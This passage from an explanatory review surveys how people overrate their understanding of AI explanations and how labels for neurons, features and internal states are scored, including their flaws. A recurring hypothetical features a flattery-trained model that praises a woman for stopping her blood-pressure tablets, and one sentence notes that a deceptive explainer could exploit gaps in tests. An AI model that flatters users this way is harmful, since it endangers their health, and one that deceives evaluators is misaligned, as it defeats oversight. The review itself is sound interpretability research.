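| Taking the prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made the online group feel that they understood more. On the test, though, the online group averaged 2.66 correct answers out of 8 and the moderated group 2.85, while guessing would give 1.86, so participants had learned only a little. Between the end of their exploration and the end of the study, 72% of the online group and 63% of the moderated group lowered their rating of their own understanding by at least a point.

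The moderated group's ratings fell after they wrote an explanation, as in the original experiments. The online group spent less time writing, about 7 minutes compared with 11, and their ratings barely changed. Taking the test didn't reduce anyone's rating much. The online group's ratings fell only when they saw their marks, and ended lower than before they had seen any explanation. So a company can't assume that asking its staff to make predictions will correct an inflated sense of understanding. The staff also need to find out how their predictions turned out.

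However, I would not treat the final ratings as participants' true level of understanding. The results page showed the correct answers with explanations, so participants probably understood the model best when they rated their understanding lowest. Someone who gave a rating of 4 could also predict poorly, because they could know which attributes matter most and still be unable to predict a particular borrower's risk. Nobody took the test before seeing the explanations, so Chromik and colleagues could not calculate how much the explanations improved predictions.

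### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied whether readers notice what an explanation leaves out. They used a decision tree and a logistic regression, which adds up weighted attributes. Both models are simple enough to explain with complete accuracy, so any misunderstanding would come from the reading and not from errors in the explanation.

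The 200 participants were British online workers, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning. The models classified people as having a high or low risk of a disease. Each participant saw one type of model and four kinds of explanation:

- the structure of the model itself;
- a bar chart of how important each attribute was overall;
- a plot of how one person's result would change as two attributes varied;
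- a counterfactual, a sentence giving the smallest change that would alter the result.

Each explanation came with two statements, one that participants could judge from the explanation and one that they could not. Participants answered "true", "false" or "cannot infer", and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. For example, they could tell from the bar chart whether glucose was the most important attribute, but not whether raising a person's insulin would raise the predicted risk, because the bars showed how much each attribute mattered without showing the direction of its effect.

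When an explanation settled whether a statement was true, participants answered correctly 85% of the time for the plot, 68% for the bar chart, 53% for the counterfactual and 50% for the model's structure. They did worse when the explanation left the question open. The counterfactual produced the best result on those statements, with only 39% of participants correctly answering "cannot infer". Participants who did well on the settled statements were no better at recognising the open ones.

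Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also easier to over-read. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that over-reading is common. The model's structure was hard to understand, yet its readers did not recognise the open statements (those the explanation doesn't settle) significantly more often than readers of the plot or the bar chart did, and only the counterfactual stood out. The answer format could also create some of the pattern. A confused reader who answers "cannot infer" to everything gets every settled statement wrong and every open one right, so a confusing explanation will look resistant to over-reading.

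The confidence ratings are more worrying, because they were misleading about what the explanation didn't contain. On settled statements, confidence was a useful signal: people who answered correctly were more confident than people who didn't, for all four kinds of explanation. On open statements, the people who were wrong tended to be more confident, significantly so for the bar chart and the model's structure.

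Readers can make the same mistake with Explanation A. If the explainer looked only at business conversations, "the model learned to flatter people about business" doesn't show whether its medical answers changed. A manager who concludes that they stayed the same is adding her own assumption.

### When scientists rely on AI

Researchers may be prone to illusions of understanding, as online workers are, even though noticing gaps in explanations is part of their job. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in *Nature* in 2024 that AI tools could give scientists such illusions. They worried that scientists might produce more while understanding less.

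One of the three illusions they describe is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which a scientist who can get an accurate prediction or a fluent answer from an AI tool may mistake that access for her own understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* similarly describes people who believe they "know" whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, and who may credit the source with more depth than it has. The manager with an oracle in the previous section would be mistaking access for understanding if she took the oracle's record for her own.

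Messeri and Crockett describe an illusion of exploratory breadth, in which scientists believe they are examining every testable hypothesis but examine only those that suit their AI tools. A team whose explainer describes individual features may look only for failures that show up in individual features. In the illusion of objectivity, scientists overlook that a tool reflects the viewpoints of its makers and those in its data. An explainer that shares much of its training with the subject model might treat a flattering reply as normal and leave it out of its explanation.

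Their article is an argument about risks, not an experiment that measured scientists' understanding with and without AI. The general mechanism is plausible, though. *The Flatland Fallacy* describes how simple explanations can leave psychology researchers feeling that they understand complex phenomena, and notes that people often report a strong feeling of knowing something they then fail to recall. How much this affects people who study training runs for a living still needs to be tested.

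### Measuring the gap

Nobody can subtract an accuracy of 60% from a rating of 5 out of 7. To compare feeling with ability, researchers need both in the same units, and the easiest way is to ask for a probability with every prediction. Overconfidence is then mean confidence minus accuracy:

O = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − cᵢ)

N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the person's stated probability that her answer to question i is right, and cᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it isn't. A negative value means she is underconfident.

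Suppose the manager answers 50 questions about the flattery-trained model, reads an explanation and answers them again. For simplicity, she states the same confidence for every question in a round.

| | Before the explanation | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 65% | 85% |
| Correct answers | 29 of 50 (58%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Overconfidence | 7 points | 25 points |
| Brier score | 0.249 | 0.303 |

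Her prediction score has risen by 2 points, or one more correct answer, while her overconfidence has more than tripled. Her ratings on every satisfaction survey will still improve, because she feels that the explanation helped her understand the model and is grateful for it.

This could easily leave the company worse off. Suppose it tests any answer that a manager is less than 80% sure of. Before reading, she would have sent all 50 questions for testing. Now she sends none, so 20 wrong predictions go untested.

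The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The manager's score worsened from about 0.25 to well above that, even though she got one more answer right.

Overconfidence, O, can be zero when errors in opposite directions cancel out. For example, a person might be 90% sure of her answers to half the questions and get 50% of them right, and be 50% sure on the other half and get 90% right. Her mean confidence and her accuracy are both 70%, so O is zero, but she is overconfident on the answers she most relies on. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of predictions that prove right, therefore has to hold at each level of confidence, not only on average.

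Almost anyone will look overconfident if the experimenters pick unusually difficult questions, which they may have to do to rule out easy guesses. Asking the same questions before and after the explanation helps, because the difficulty affects both rounds. Small tests are also noisy. With 50 questions, one person's accuracy has a standard error of about 7 points, so the manager's initial overconfidence of 7 points could be chance, while 25 points probably isn't.

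The figures from Xuan and colleagues allow a rough estimate of overconfidence in real people. On settled statements, mean confidence was 72% and accuracy averaged 64% across the four kinds of explanation, so overconfidence was 8 points. On open statements, mean confidence was 67%, but even the most accurate kind of explanation, the counterfactual, reached only 39% accuracy, so overconfidence was at least 28 points. A test that asked only questions the explanation answers would have missed most of this overconfidence.

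Explanations don't always widen the gap between felt and tested understanding. Papantonis and Belle report one study in which explanations improved both. A rating of felt understanding alone can't distinguish that outcome from the manager's. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the American defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) see promise in asking people to predict an AI's decisions and then interviewing them. The interview can show why someone was confident, which is useful when their prediction was wrong.

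### Whether the feeling is evidence of truth

The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that the sense of understanding is no reason to think an explanation is true. People have felt it about false theories too. Physicians who explained illness by an imbalance of the four humours presumably found the explanation satisfying. Trout also argued that overconfidence and hindsight, which makes a known result seem to have been predictable, can produce the feeling whether or not the explanation is correct. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) likewise argues that people's sense of understanding often doesn't match how well they understand, and that this may be true of scientists too.

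Some false theories are satisfying, so the feeling of understanding isn't proof that an explanation is true, but it can still be evidence if it is more common with true explanations than with false ones. Suppose half of the explanations a manager reads are true. If she feels that she understands 80% of the true ones and 70% of the false ones, the feeling should raise her probability that an explanation is true from 50% to only 53%. If the rates are 80% and 20%, the feeling should raise that probability to 80%. Trout's conclusion holds only if the two rates are about equal, which depends on the particular people and explanations.

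Trout's critics can accept his examples but deny that the rates are equal for everyone. Stephen Grimm, another philosopher, has argued that the feeling is reliable when a person's background beliefs are accurate. Feedback is another reason to expect it to be reliable in trained people. An engineer who has explained 200 training runs and checked each explanation against reruns has had many chances to notice when she felt she understood a run but didn't. Physicians who believed in the four humours had much poorer feedback, because many patients recover whatever the treatment.

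The success of science supports this reply less than it might seem to. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, allows that scientists' understanding may be patchy, like laypeople's, and attributes the success of science partly to how scientists draw on other people's understanding. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends preregistration (committing to a prediction and an analysis before seeing the data) and formal models to expose false understanding. If scientists catch errors with the help of colleagues and such methods, science can work well even when an individual scientist's feeling of understanding is a poor guide.

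Research on moments of insight gives reasons both to trust the feeling of understanding and to doubt it. Gwern's *'illusion-of-depth bias' directory* lists two papers by Laukkonen and colleagues. The 2021 paper reports that "aha" experiences predict correct solutions to problems, and the 2022 paper reports that an irrelevant insight can make a claim about the world seem true. The feeling might therefore be reliable when it comes from working on the problem itself, and misleading when something else causes it.

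That something else could easily be fluent writing. An engineer may have learned to judge explanations from human colleagues, who tend to become vague when they don't know the answer. An AI can write just as fluently about a run it has completely misread. The engineer's experience would be real, but the cues she learned would no longer work, so she would need fresh feedback on AI-written explanations before relying on it.

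To separate the two views, researchers could give people a mixture of true and false explanations of training runs, all equally well written, and ask them to rate how well they feel they understand each one before making any predictions. The researchers could then check whether each person's predictions improve more with the explanations that person rates highly. The ratings should be compared only within each person, because some people give everything a 6. If Trout is right, ratings should have little or no relationship to improvement when the writing is equally good, even among experienced researchers. If the reply is right, the relationship should be clear among people who have had feedback on similar runs, and weaker among novices.

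Experienced researchers differ from novices in many other ways, so it would be better to assign the feedback at random. Half of a group could see the real outcome after each of their first 100 explanations, while the other half saw none. Everyone would then move on to new runs. If ratings tracked predictive gain only in the group that had received feedback, the feeling would be a signal that people can learn to use. If they tracked it in neither group, even an experienced researcher's sense that an explanation is right should not be a reason to approve a training run.

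## Scoring explanations of neurons and features by simulation

Researchers can test a label for a neuron or feature by checking whether a reader can use it to predict where the neuron or feature will respond in new text, so no one has to judge how convincing the label is. The reader can be another AI system, which lets the test cover hundreds of thousands of neurons without a person looking at any of them. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the method at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes it as standard for both neurons and sparse autoencoder features.

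### How the score works

GPT-4 wrote each label from the texts that most strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, with the neuron's activation shown beside every token. It then used only the label to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some new excerpts. Bills and colleagues scored the label by how closely these predictions correlated with the real activations.

Some accounts give different numbers of texts from Atkinson and Feucht's. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), which reused OpenAI's code, gives 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens, with the top five going to the explainer instead of the top 20. The accounts may disagree on five or 20 because they are counting different things. A version of the protocol in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) selects the 20 strongest excerpts but shows the explainer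 only five of them. It then tests the label on five more strong excerpts and five random ones.

The simulation score is the ordinary correlation coefficient, taken over all the tokens in all the test excerpts together:

r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[ Σ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² ]

Here aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages. A score of 1 means the simulated activations have a perfect positive linear relationship with the real ones, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Doubling every prediction leaves r unchanged, so a label can score 1 without conveying how strongly the neuron fires, as long as it conveys where.

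Bills and colleagues used correlation in place of ablation scoring, a stricter measure that takes a lot of compute, and found it a reasonable proxy. Ablation scoring replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the subject model's next-token probabilities change. The score is 1 − D(simulated)/D(mean), where D(simulated) is the average change from that replacement and D(mean) is the change when the neuron is instead fixed at its average value. A label scores 1 if the replacement doesn't change the probabilities, and 0 if it changes them as much as fixing the neuron at its average value does.

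### GPT-4's labels for GPT-2

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 of these neurons per layer, and OpenAI published a label and a score for each of the 307,200 neurons. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of labels scored poorly. Over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, or roughly one in 300 if that number was close to 1,000, but OpenAI said most of the neurons with these labels were not very interesting.

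The average score in layer 10 was 0.147. According to Atkinson and Feucht, it was 0.718 for directions in the same layer that the team had adjusted step by step to be easier to explain. But that procedure adjusts each direction specifically to raise its simulation score, so some of the increase may come from fitting the directions to the test. Scores also rose slowly as explainers got larger and fell steeply as subject models got larger, which is discouraging for labeling frontier models.

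OpenAI also paid contractors to write explanations, and GPT-4's were worse than the human ones. Contractors also evaluated explanations and tended to prefer those with higher scores. This check was important because GPT-4 was both explainer and simulator, so in principle its explanations could have contained hints that helped the simulation but that no person would understand. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) recommends using two different models for this reason, and adds that the score could also be inflated if the explainer and simulator misunderstand a concept in the same way.

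People can rate labels highly even when simulation scores are low. In a study by Lee and colleagues, five team members rated labels from 1 to 5 while viewing each neuron's activations. They used only neurons whose published scores were above 0.35. GPT-4's labels, written with OpenAI's original prompt, got an average rating of almost 4.4. The average simulation score for neurons selected in the same way was 0.23, a correlation that accounts for only about 5% of the variation in activity.

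Part of the shortfall may come from the simulator, a version of GPT-3.5 that was weaker than GPT-4. The raters could tell better labels from worse ones. When GPT-3.5 wrote the labels, the prompts whose labels people rated highest and lowest also had the highest and lowest simulation scores, respectively. But a manager who saw a rating of 4.4 would misjudge how well she could predict the neuron.

### The word "stop"

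GPT-4's explanations of the neurons that Bills and colleagues examined tended to be too broad. One of these neurons fired at the end of "don't stop". *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that an explanation covering every "stop" still gets a high score for a neuron that fires on the word only after "don't" or "can't".

Suppose a 100-token text contains the word "stop" eight times, and the feature fires, at full strength, only on the two that follow "don't". Precision is the share of a label's predicted firings that happen, and recall is the share of actual firings that the label predicts. The table compares three labels, first on the whole text and then on 20 of its tokens that include the two where the feature fires but no other "stop".

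| Label | Precision, 100 tokens | Recall, 100 tokens | Correlation, 100 tokens | Correlation, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The word *stop*" | 25% | 100% | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| "*Stop* in the phrase *don't stop me*" (one of the two cases) | 100% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| "*Stop* after *don't*" | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Six of the broad label's eight predictions are wrong on the whole text, and the label scores worse than the narrow one. But it scores 1.0 on the excerpts around the true cases, where it is indistinguishable from the correct label. Simulation scoring relies heavily on these kinds of excerpts because it tests labels where the feature is most active.

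Mixing in random excerpts helps less than one would expect. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, using a similar example about years. If a fraction p of all excerpts contain a "stop" that doesn't follow "don't", the chance that at least one of five random excerpts contains one is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or about 5p when p is small. If p is one in 1,000, the test has a 0.5% chance of including an excerpt that shows the label is too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* adds that the problem is worse in larger autoencoders because their features are rarer and more specific.

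### Detection and fuzzing

In 2024, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, developed two tests that need less compute than simulation. Both treat a label as a classifier that should distinguish texts that activate the feature from texts that don't.

In detection, a scoring model reads the label and a handful of excerpts and decides which excerpts contain the feature. EleutherAI used 50 activating excerpts per feature, five from each tenth of the range of activations, and 20 random non-activating ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of activating excerpts that the scorer accepts and the share of non-activating excerpts that it rejects, so guessing gives 50%.

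In fuzzing, every excerpt activates the feature and has some tokens marked. In five of the seven excerpts, the marks are on the tokens that activate the feature, and in the other two they are on tokens chosen at random from the other tokens. The scorer has to say which excerpts are marked correctly. A label could pass detection by describing the general topic of the excerpts, but fuzzing also tests whether it identifies the right words.

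Both tests need far less text than simulation. At July 2024 prices, EleutherAI estimated that scoring a million features with GPT-4o mini would cost about $125 by either test and $4,700 by simulation. The average of the two scores correlated with the simulation score at 0.61. A serious weakness of fuzzing was that the scorers largely failed to recognise the wrongly marked excerpts, even though the wrong marks were random.

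Neither test by itself fixes the problem with "stop". If none of the 20 random excerpts contains the word, a scorer given the label "the word *stop*" accepts all 50 activating excerpts and rejects all 20 random ones, for a balanced accuracy of 100%. It does just as well at fuzzing, because a randomly marked token is hardly ever "stop". But if all 20 non-activating excerpts contained phrases like "please stop", its balanced accuracy on detection would fall to 50%, the same as guessing.

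One remedy is to choose harder negative examples. EleutherAI proposed using texts that activate features with similar directions, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses such a test alongside the usual one. In that paper, two language models write labels and each tests the other's, so neither tests its own. Another remedy is to let the explainer run experiments. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an agent propose competing hypotheses about a feature and test them on prompts written for that purpose. The resulting labels were better than those written in one attempt. An agent that doubted the broad label could write one sentence with "don't stop" and another with "please stop" and see which activated the feature.

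Some features are better explained by their effect on the model's output than by the texts that activate them. EleutherAI describes one that fired on various function words and punctuation, but made female pronouns such as "she" and "her" more likely to come next. The label "promotes female pronouns" would do badly at detection, even though it describes the feature's role, while "function words and punctuation" fits the texts but reveals almost nothing about that role. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, therefore added intervention scoring, which tests a label against what happens when researchers change the feature. They found that it can explain features that the other methods miss.

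### Testing the best labels more strictly

Huang and colleagues took 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 and tested each label in two ways.

The observational test checked whether the neuron fired on everything the label covered and nothing else. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences. A sentence that didn't activate the neuron counted as a false prediction. The researchers then searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered it. They checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% valid.

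The labels had an average precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50. For example, the neuron labelled "days of the week" did not fire on a sentence about Thursday but did fire on one about Philadelphia. Huang and colleagues combined precision and recall into an F1 score (their harmonic mean), which averaged 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons. So the labels carried information, but they were often wrong about when a neuron would fire, even though they came from the top 0.6%.

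The F1 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation scores. This is weaker evidence against the simulation scores than it seems, because every label in the sample had already scored between 0.8 and 1, and correlations usually shrink when scores vary so little. Huang and colleagues' test also counts any activation above zero as firing, however faint, while OpenAI had claimed only that these labels accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activity, so a label can be right about the strong activations and still do poorly on the test.

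But weak activations matter too. Oikarinen and Weng switched off the neurons of an image classifier, ResNet-50, one at a time and measured how much the outputs changed. The 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, on average, and the top 10% for about 31%. The same may not hold in a language model, but this result is a reason not to assume that a neuron's strongest activations show everything it does.

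The intervention test checks whether the model uses a neuron as its label suggests. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The test runs the sentence again, but replaces the activation of a neuron labelled "years" with the value it has when the sentence is about 2000. If the neuron represents the year, the answer should change to 2001.

Swapping a single neuron didn't change the answer in any of the tasks they tried, so they swapped groups of neurons. They tested four concepts (numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations) with two tasks each. For each concept, they swapped the neurons in a layer that GPT-4's scores ranked highest. This had about as much effect as swapping random neurons, except for numbers. Swapping neurons chosen only because their activity tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect. In the first layer, the top 20% of those neurons accounted for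 80% of the effect.

In that comparison, a simple method found these concepts, so the labels didn't fail because the concepts were spread too thinly across neurons for any method to find. An engineer who tried to reduce the flattery by editing the neurons labelled "praise" might do no better than if she had picked neurons at random. Huang and colleagues tested neurons, though, and features from a sparse autoencoder could do better.

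They also found that many labels are too vague to test cleanly. More than 30% of the labels in OpenAI's dataset contain the phrase "related to", and others have the form "geographical locations, particularly related to Shanghai". It isn't clear whether a neuron with that label should fire on Paris.

### How reliable the scores are now

Most current work scores features instead of neurons, and the averages are much higher. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, report mean simulation scores of 0.57 to 0.71 for features of a small model, Pythia-160M, depending on which body of text they used. They wanted to know whether a feature's score stays the same if somebody repeats the evaluation with slightly different choices. To measure this they used the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

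ICC = σ²(between features) / [σ²(between features) + σ²(within a feature)]

An ICC of 1 would mean that each feature gets the same score every time, and they treat anything below 0.5 as poor.

| What changed between evaluations | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The random draw of activating texts | −0.02 and −0.05 | 0.18 and 0.07 | 0.35 and 0.16 |
| The body of text | 0.03 and 0.16 | 0.15 and 0.41 | 0.08 and 0.02 |
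| The explainer | 0.57 and 0.44 | 0.75 and 0.85 | 0.30 and 0.13 |
| The wording of the label | 0.86 and 0.93 | 0.82 and 0.93 | 0.24 and 0.27 |

In each cell the first ICC is for Pythia-160M and the second is for a larger model, Apertus-8B. Rewording a label barely affects its simulation or detection score, which suggests that these scores depend on the label's meaning. Drawing a different set of texts from the same source reshuffles the scores almost completely. After a new draw, the ten features that scored highest on simulation or detection overlapped with the previous ten no more than expected by chance. A score may legitimately change on a new body of text, because some features are specific to one kind of writing, but that doesn't explain changes between draws from the same source.

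The average score over about 250 features is much steadier than the score of any one feature, but deciding whether to trust a single label, such as "responds to praise of somebody's plan", requires the individual score. Averaging several draws would make that score steadier. If the draws' errors are independent, the standard formula for the reliability of an average implies that raising the detection ICC on Pythia-160M from 0.18 to 0.75 would take about 14 draws, and reaching 0.75 on Apertus-8B would take about 40. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that every paper report the number of draws and at least one measure of stability.

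Test items can also reveal their own answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of feature labels, and found that 91% of the activating excerpts had their strongest activation exactly in the middle. A rule that ignored the label and accepted an excerpt whenever the middle token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the site's code. A second rule, which only counted the marks and depended less on that reconstruction, scored 0.969.

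Chen found a similar shortcut in OpenAI's original data. The files list each neuron's five most strongly activating excerpts first. Predicting activity on every token of those five and none elsewhere gave an average correlation of 0.227 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 never saw that order, so it wasn't cheating. But a score of 0.227 can come from picking out the right excerpts, with no idea which words in them matter. Chen separates the two skills with this formula:

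r = r_w √[(1 − η²)(1 − η̂²)] + r_b η η̂

The first term is the part of the score that comes from finding the right tokens within excerpts, and the second is the part that comes from telling active excerpts from inactive ones. r_w is the correlation between real and predicted activations after subtracting each excerpt's average, and r_b is the correlation between the excerpts' real and predicted averages. η² and η̂² are the shares of the real and predicted variation that lie between excerpts.

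EleutherAI's current software, delphi, also leaked test data to the explainer. Because of how delphi draws samples, the explainer had already received ten of the 50 test excerpts for each feature in Chen's setup.

Scoring models can still use the labels. Chen cut new excerpts so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere, and gave a commercial model, Jev, either the feature's own label or one belonging to another feature. The average correlation over 49 features was 0.331 with the right label and 0.013 with the wrong one. The difference approximates a predictive gain and is much more informative than 0.331 alone. Chen's preregistered test did not show that the shortcut had changed which features ranked highest, although with one scorer and 49 features it could have missed a modest effect.

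One response is to drop the label from the evaluation. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) provides two such scores, including intruder detection, in which a judge must find the odd one out among texts that activate a feature. If the judge can do it, the texts have something recognisable in common. These scores help compare sparse autoencoders, but they can't show whether a feature's label is right.

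### Labels for networks that were never trained

A high score from a careful test is good evidence that the label describes where the feature tends to fire on texts like those in the test, but not that the feature came from training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by scoring features of untrained networks.

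One study took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and compared each with random versions of itself, including the model before its first training step and versions with random numbers in place of the trained weights. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on all the versions, had a Llama model with 70 billion weights label 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored the labels mainly by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector every time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation, and the scores dropped to nearly chance.

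A likely reason is that a random network still treats the same word in much the same way each time. A feature can fire on "basketball" in a network that has learned nothing about sport, and such a feature is very easy to label. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different words. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In random models, features at every depth mostly responded to only one or a few words. The scores did not reflect this effect of training.

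The overlap isn't universal. The random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored relatively low, and other researchers had earlier found a clear gap between trained and random single-layer networks. Heap and colleagues conclude that researchers should routinely run the same evaluation on a random network for comparison.

Fine-tuning raises a subtler version of the same difficulty. If the label "responds to praise of a plan" scores 0.9 on the flattery-trained model, it might have scored 0.9 before the run too, because the pretraining data of GPT-style models contains plenty of praise. To learn what the run changed, the manager would at least need to compare the feature's activity and effects before and after the run, on both business and medical questions.

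OpenAI acknowledged a related limit in 2023. Its labels describe a correlation between texts and a neuron's activity, not the mechanism that produces it, so even a high-scoring label could fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text. A new training run may produce those conditions. The score also depends on the explainer trying to be accurate, since a deceptive explainer could exploit cases that the test leaves out.

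In nearly all this work the simulator is a language model, so the scores don't show whether a person could use the label. A model may catch hints in a vague label that a person would miss, or miss an implication that a person would find obvious. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) did test labels with people. It replaced free-form labels with a structured language for describing patterns, which is one way to address vague wording such as "related to". The structured labels were as accurate as ordinary ones on automatic tests, and more concise and consistent. In user studies, they helped people build accurate mental models of features.

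## Identifying an internal state versus describing it truly

A feature label describes only one direction in a model's internal activity, so understanding a whole internal state requires combining many labels. A natural language autoencoder instead describes the whole state in a few short passages. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the method at Anthropic in May, and the company uses it to audit new models before release. While a simulation score tests a label on new text, the autoencoder's score measures how well a second model can rebuild the state from the passages, and passages that contain false claims can still score well.

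### From numbers to English and back

The method starts with h, the list of activations at one layer of the subject model on one token. The researchers make two modified copies of the subject model:

- The **verbaliser** turns h into text. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector, and h goes into the prompt where the numbers for a word would normally go.
- The **reconstructor** turns the text back into numbers. It has only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads the description and outputs ĥ, its estimate of h.

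The reconstructor sees neither h nor the original conversation, so the description is its only source of information about this particular state. The two copies train together to reduce the reconstruction loss:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

This is the squared distance between the real state h and the rebuilt state ĥ, with h scaled to length 1. Each training step adjusts the reconstructor's weights to bring ĥ closer to h. The verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to produce descriptions that led to a closer ĥ.

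This loss does not require readable English, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers prevent this in two ways, the first of which is a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses.

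Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe the second safeguard, a penalty for drifting away from the warm-start style. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

D = Σ p log(p/q)

The sum runs over every possible next token, where p is the probability the verbaliser now gives a token and q is the probability it gave after the warm start. D is zero if the probabilities haven't changed, and it grows quickly if the verbaliser starts to favour strings that were very unlikely after the warm start.

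Researchers report the quality of the reconstructions as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

h̄ is the average state. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If states lie at an average squared distance of 0.40 from h̄, and reconstructions lie at 0.12 from the real states, the FVE is 1 − 0.12/0.40 = 0.70. The warm start alone usually gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reach about 0.6 to 0.8.

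FVE compares lists of numbers and doesn't check any claims, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the claims are true. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), still counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, because nobody can directly check what an activation encodes.

### A unique description with a false detail

A description identifies an internal state if it picks that state out from others, and describes it truly if what it says about the state is true. Suppose the company saves one internal state from each of 1,000 conversations with the flattery-trained model, just before the model replies. Only one conversation is about medication. In it, the woman has stopped taking her blood-pressure tablets, and the model is about to congratulate her.

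| Description of the state | Identifies it? | True of it? |
|---|---|---|
| "A woman has stopped her blood-pressure tablets; praise is about to follow" | Yes | Yes |
| "A woman has stopped her blood-pressure tablets; a warning is about to follow" | Yes | No |
| "A user has written to the model" | No | Yes |

Anyone who read the second description could find the right conversation among the 1,000, but a manager who believed it would predict the wrong reply because the detail she needed is false. The third description is true but useless. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measures a description's informativeness as −log μ, where μ is the share of states it is true of. A description true of every state scores 0, and one true of a single state in 1,000 scores about 6.9 with natural logarithms. A verbaliser should therefore aim for the most informative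 description that is still true, but the reconstruction loss doesn't include the requirement that it be true.

Real descriptions contain many false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) report that the source texts supported 64% of the claims about themes made by Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6, but only 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% of those about finer details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the overall rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

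Zhang and Turner then tested how much reconstruction depends on true statements. They trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The first had the normal warm start. For the second, they told Claude to make every statement in its guesses false. The normal autoencoder finished with an FVE of 0.70 and the second with 0.68, even though a judge model found only 0.7% of the second one's claims plausible, meaning true of the text. The normal autoencoder's share of plausible claims was also low, falling from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training.

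A likely reason is that the reconstructor gets most of its information from a small part of the description. Even when Claude made things up, it almost always quoted the last word of the snippet correctly. Zhang and Turner trained another autoencoder only on the final paragraph of each guess, which covers the last token, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also have helped if they varied with the text in ways the reconstructor could learn. Anthropic's larger autoencoder makes far more true claims than these small ones but has a lower FVE, 0.61, so a higher FVE is not a sign of more truthful text.

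### Line-ups of true and false accounts

Denamganaï tested identification and truth separately on one publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. Running so many comparisons with people was impractical, so the reconstructor stood in for the human reader. It turned each candidate account, c, into a rebuilt state, and the account's score was the cosine of the angle between that state and the real one:

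score(c) = cos(reconstructor(c), h)

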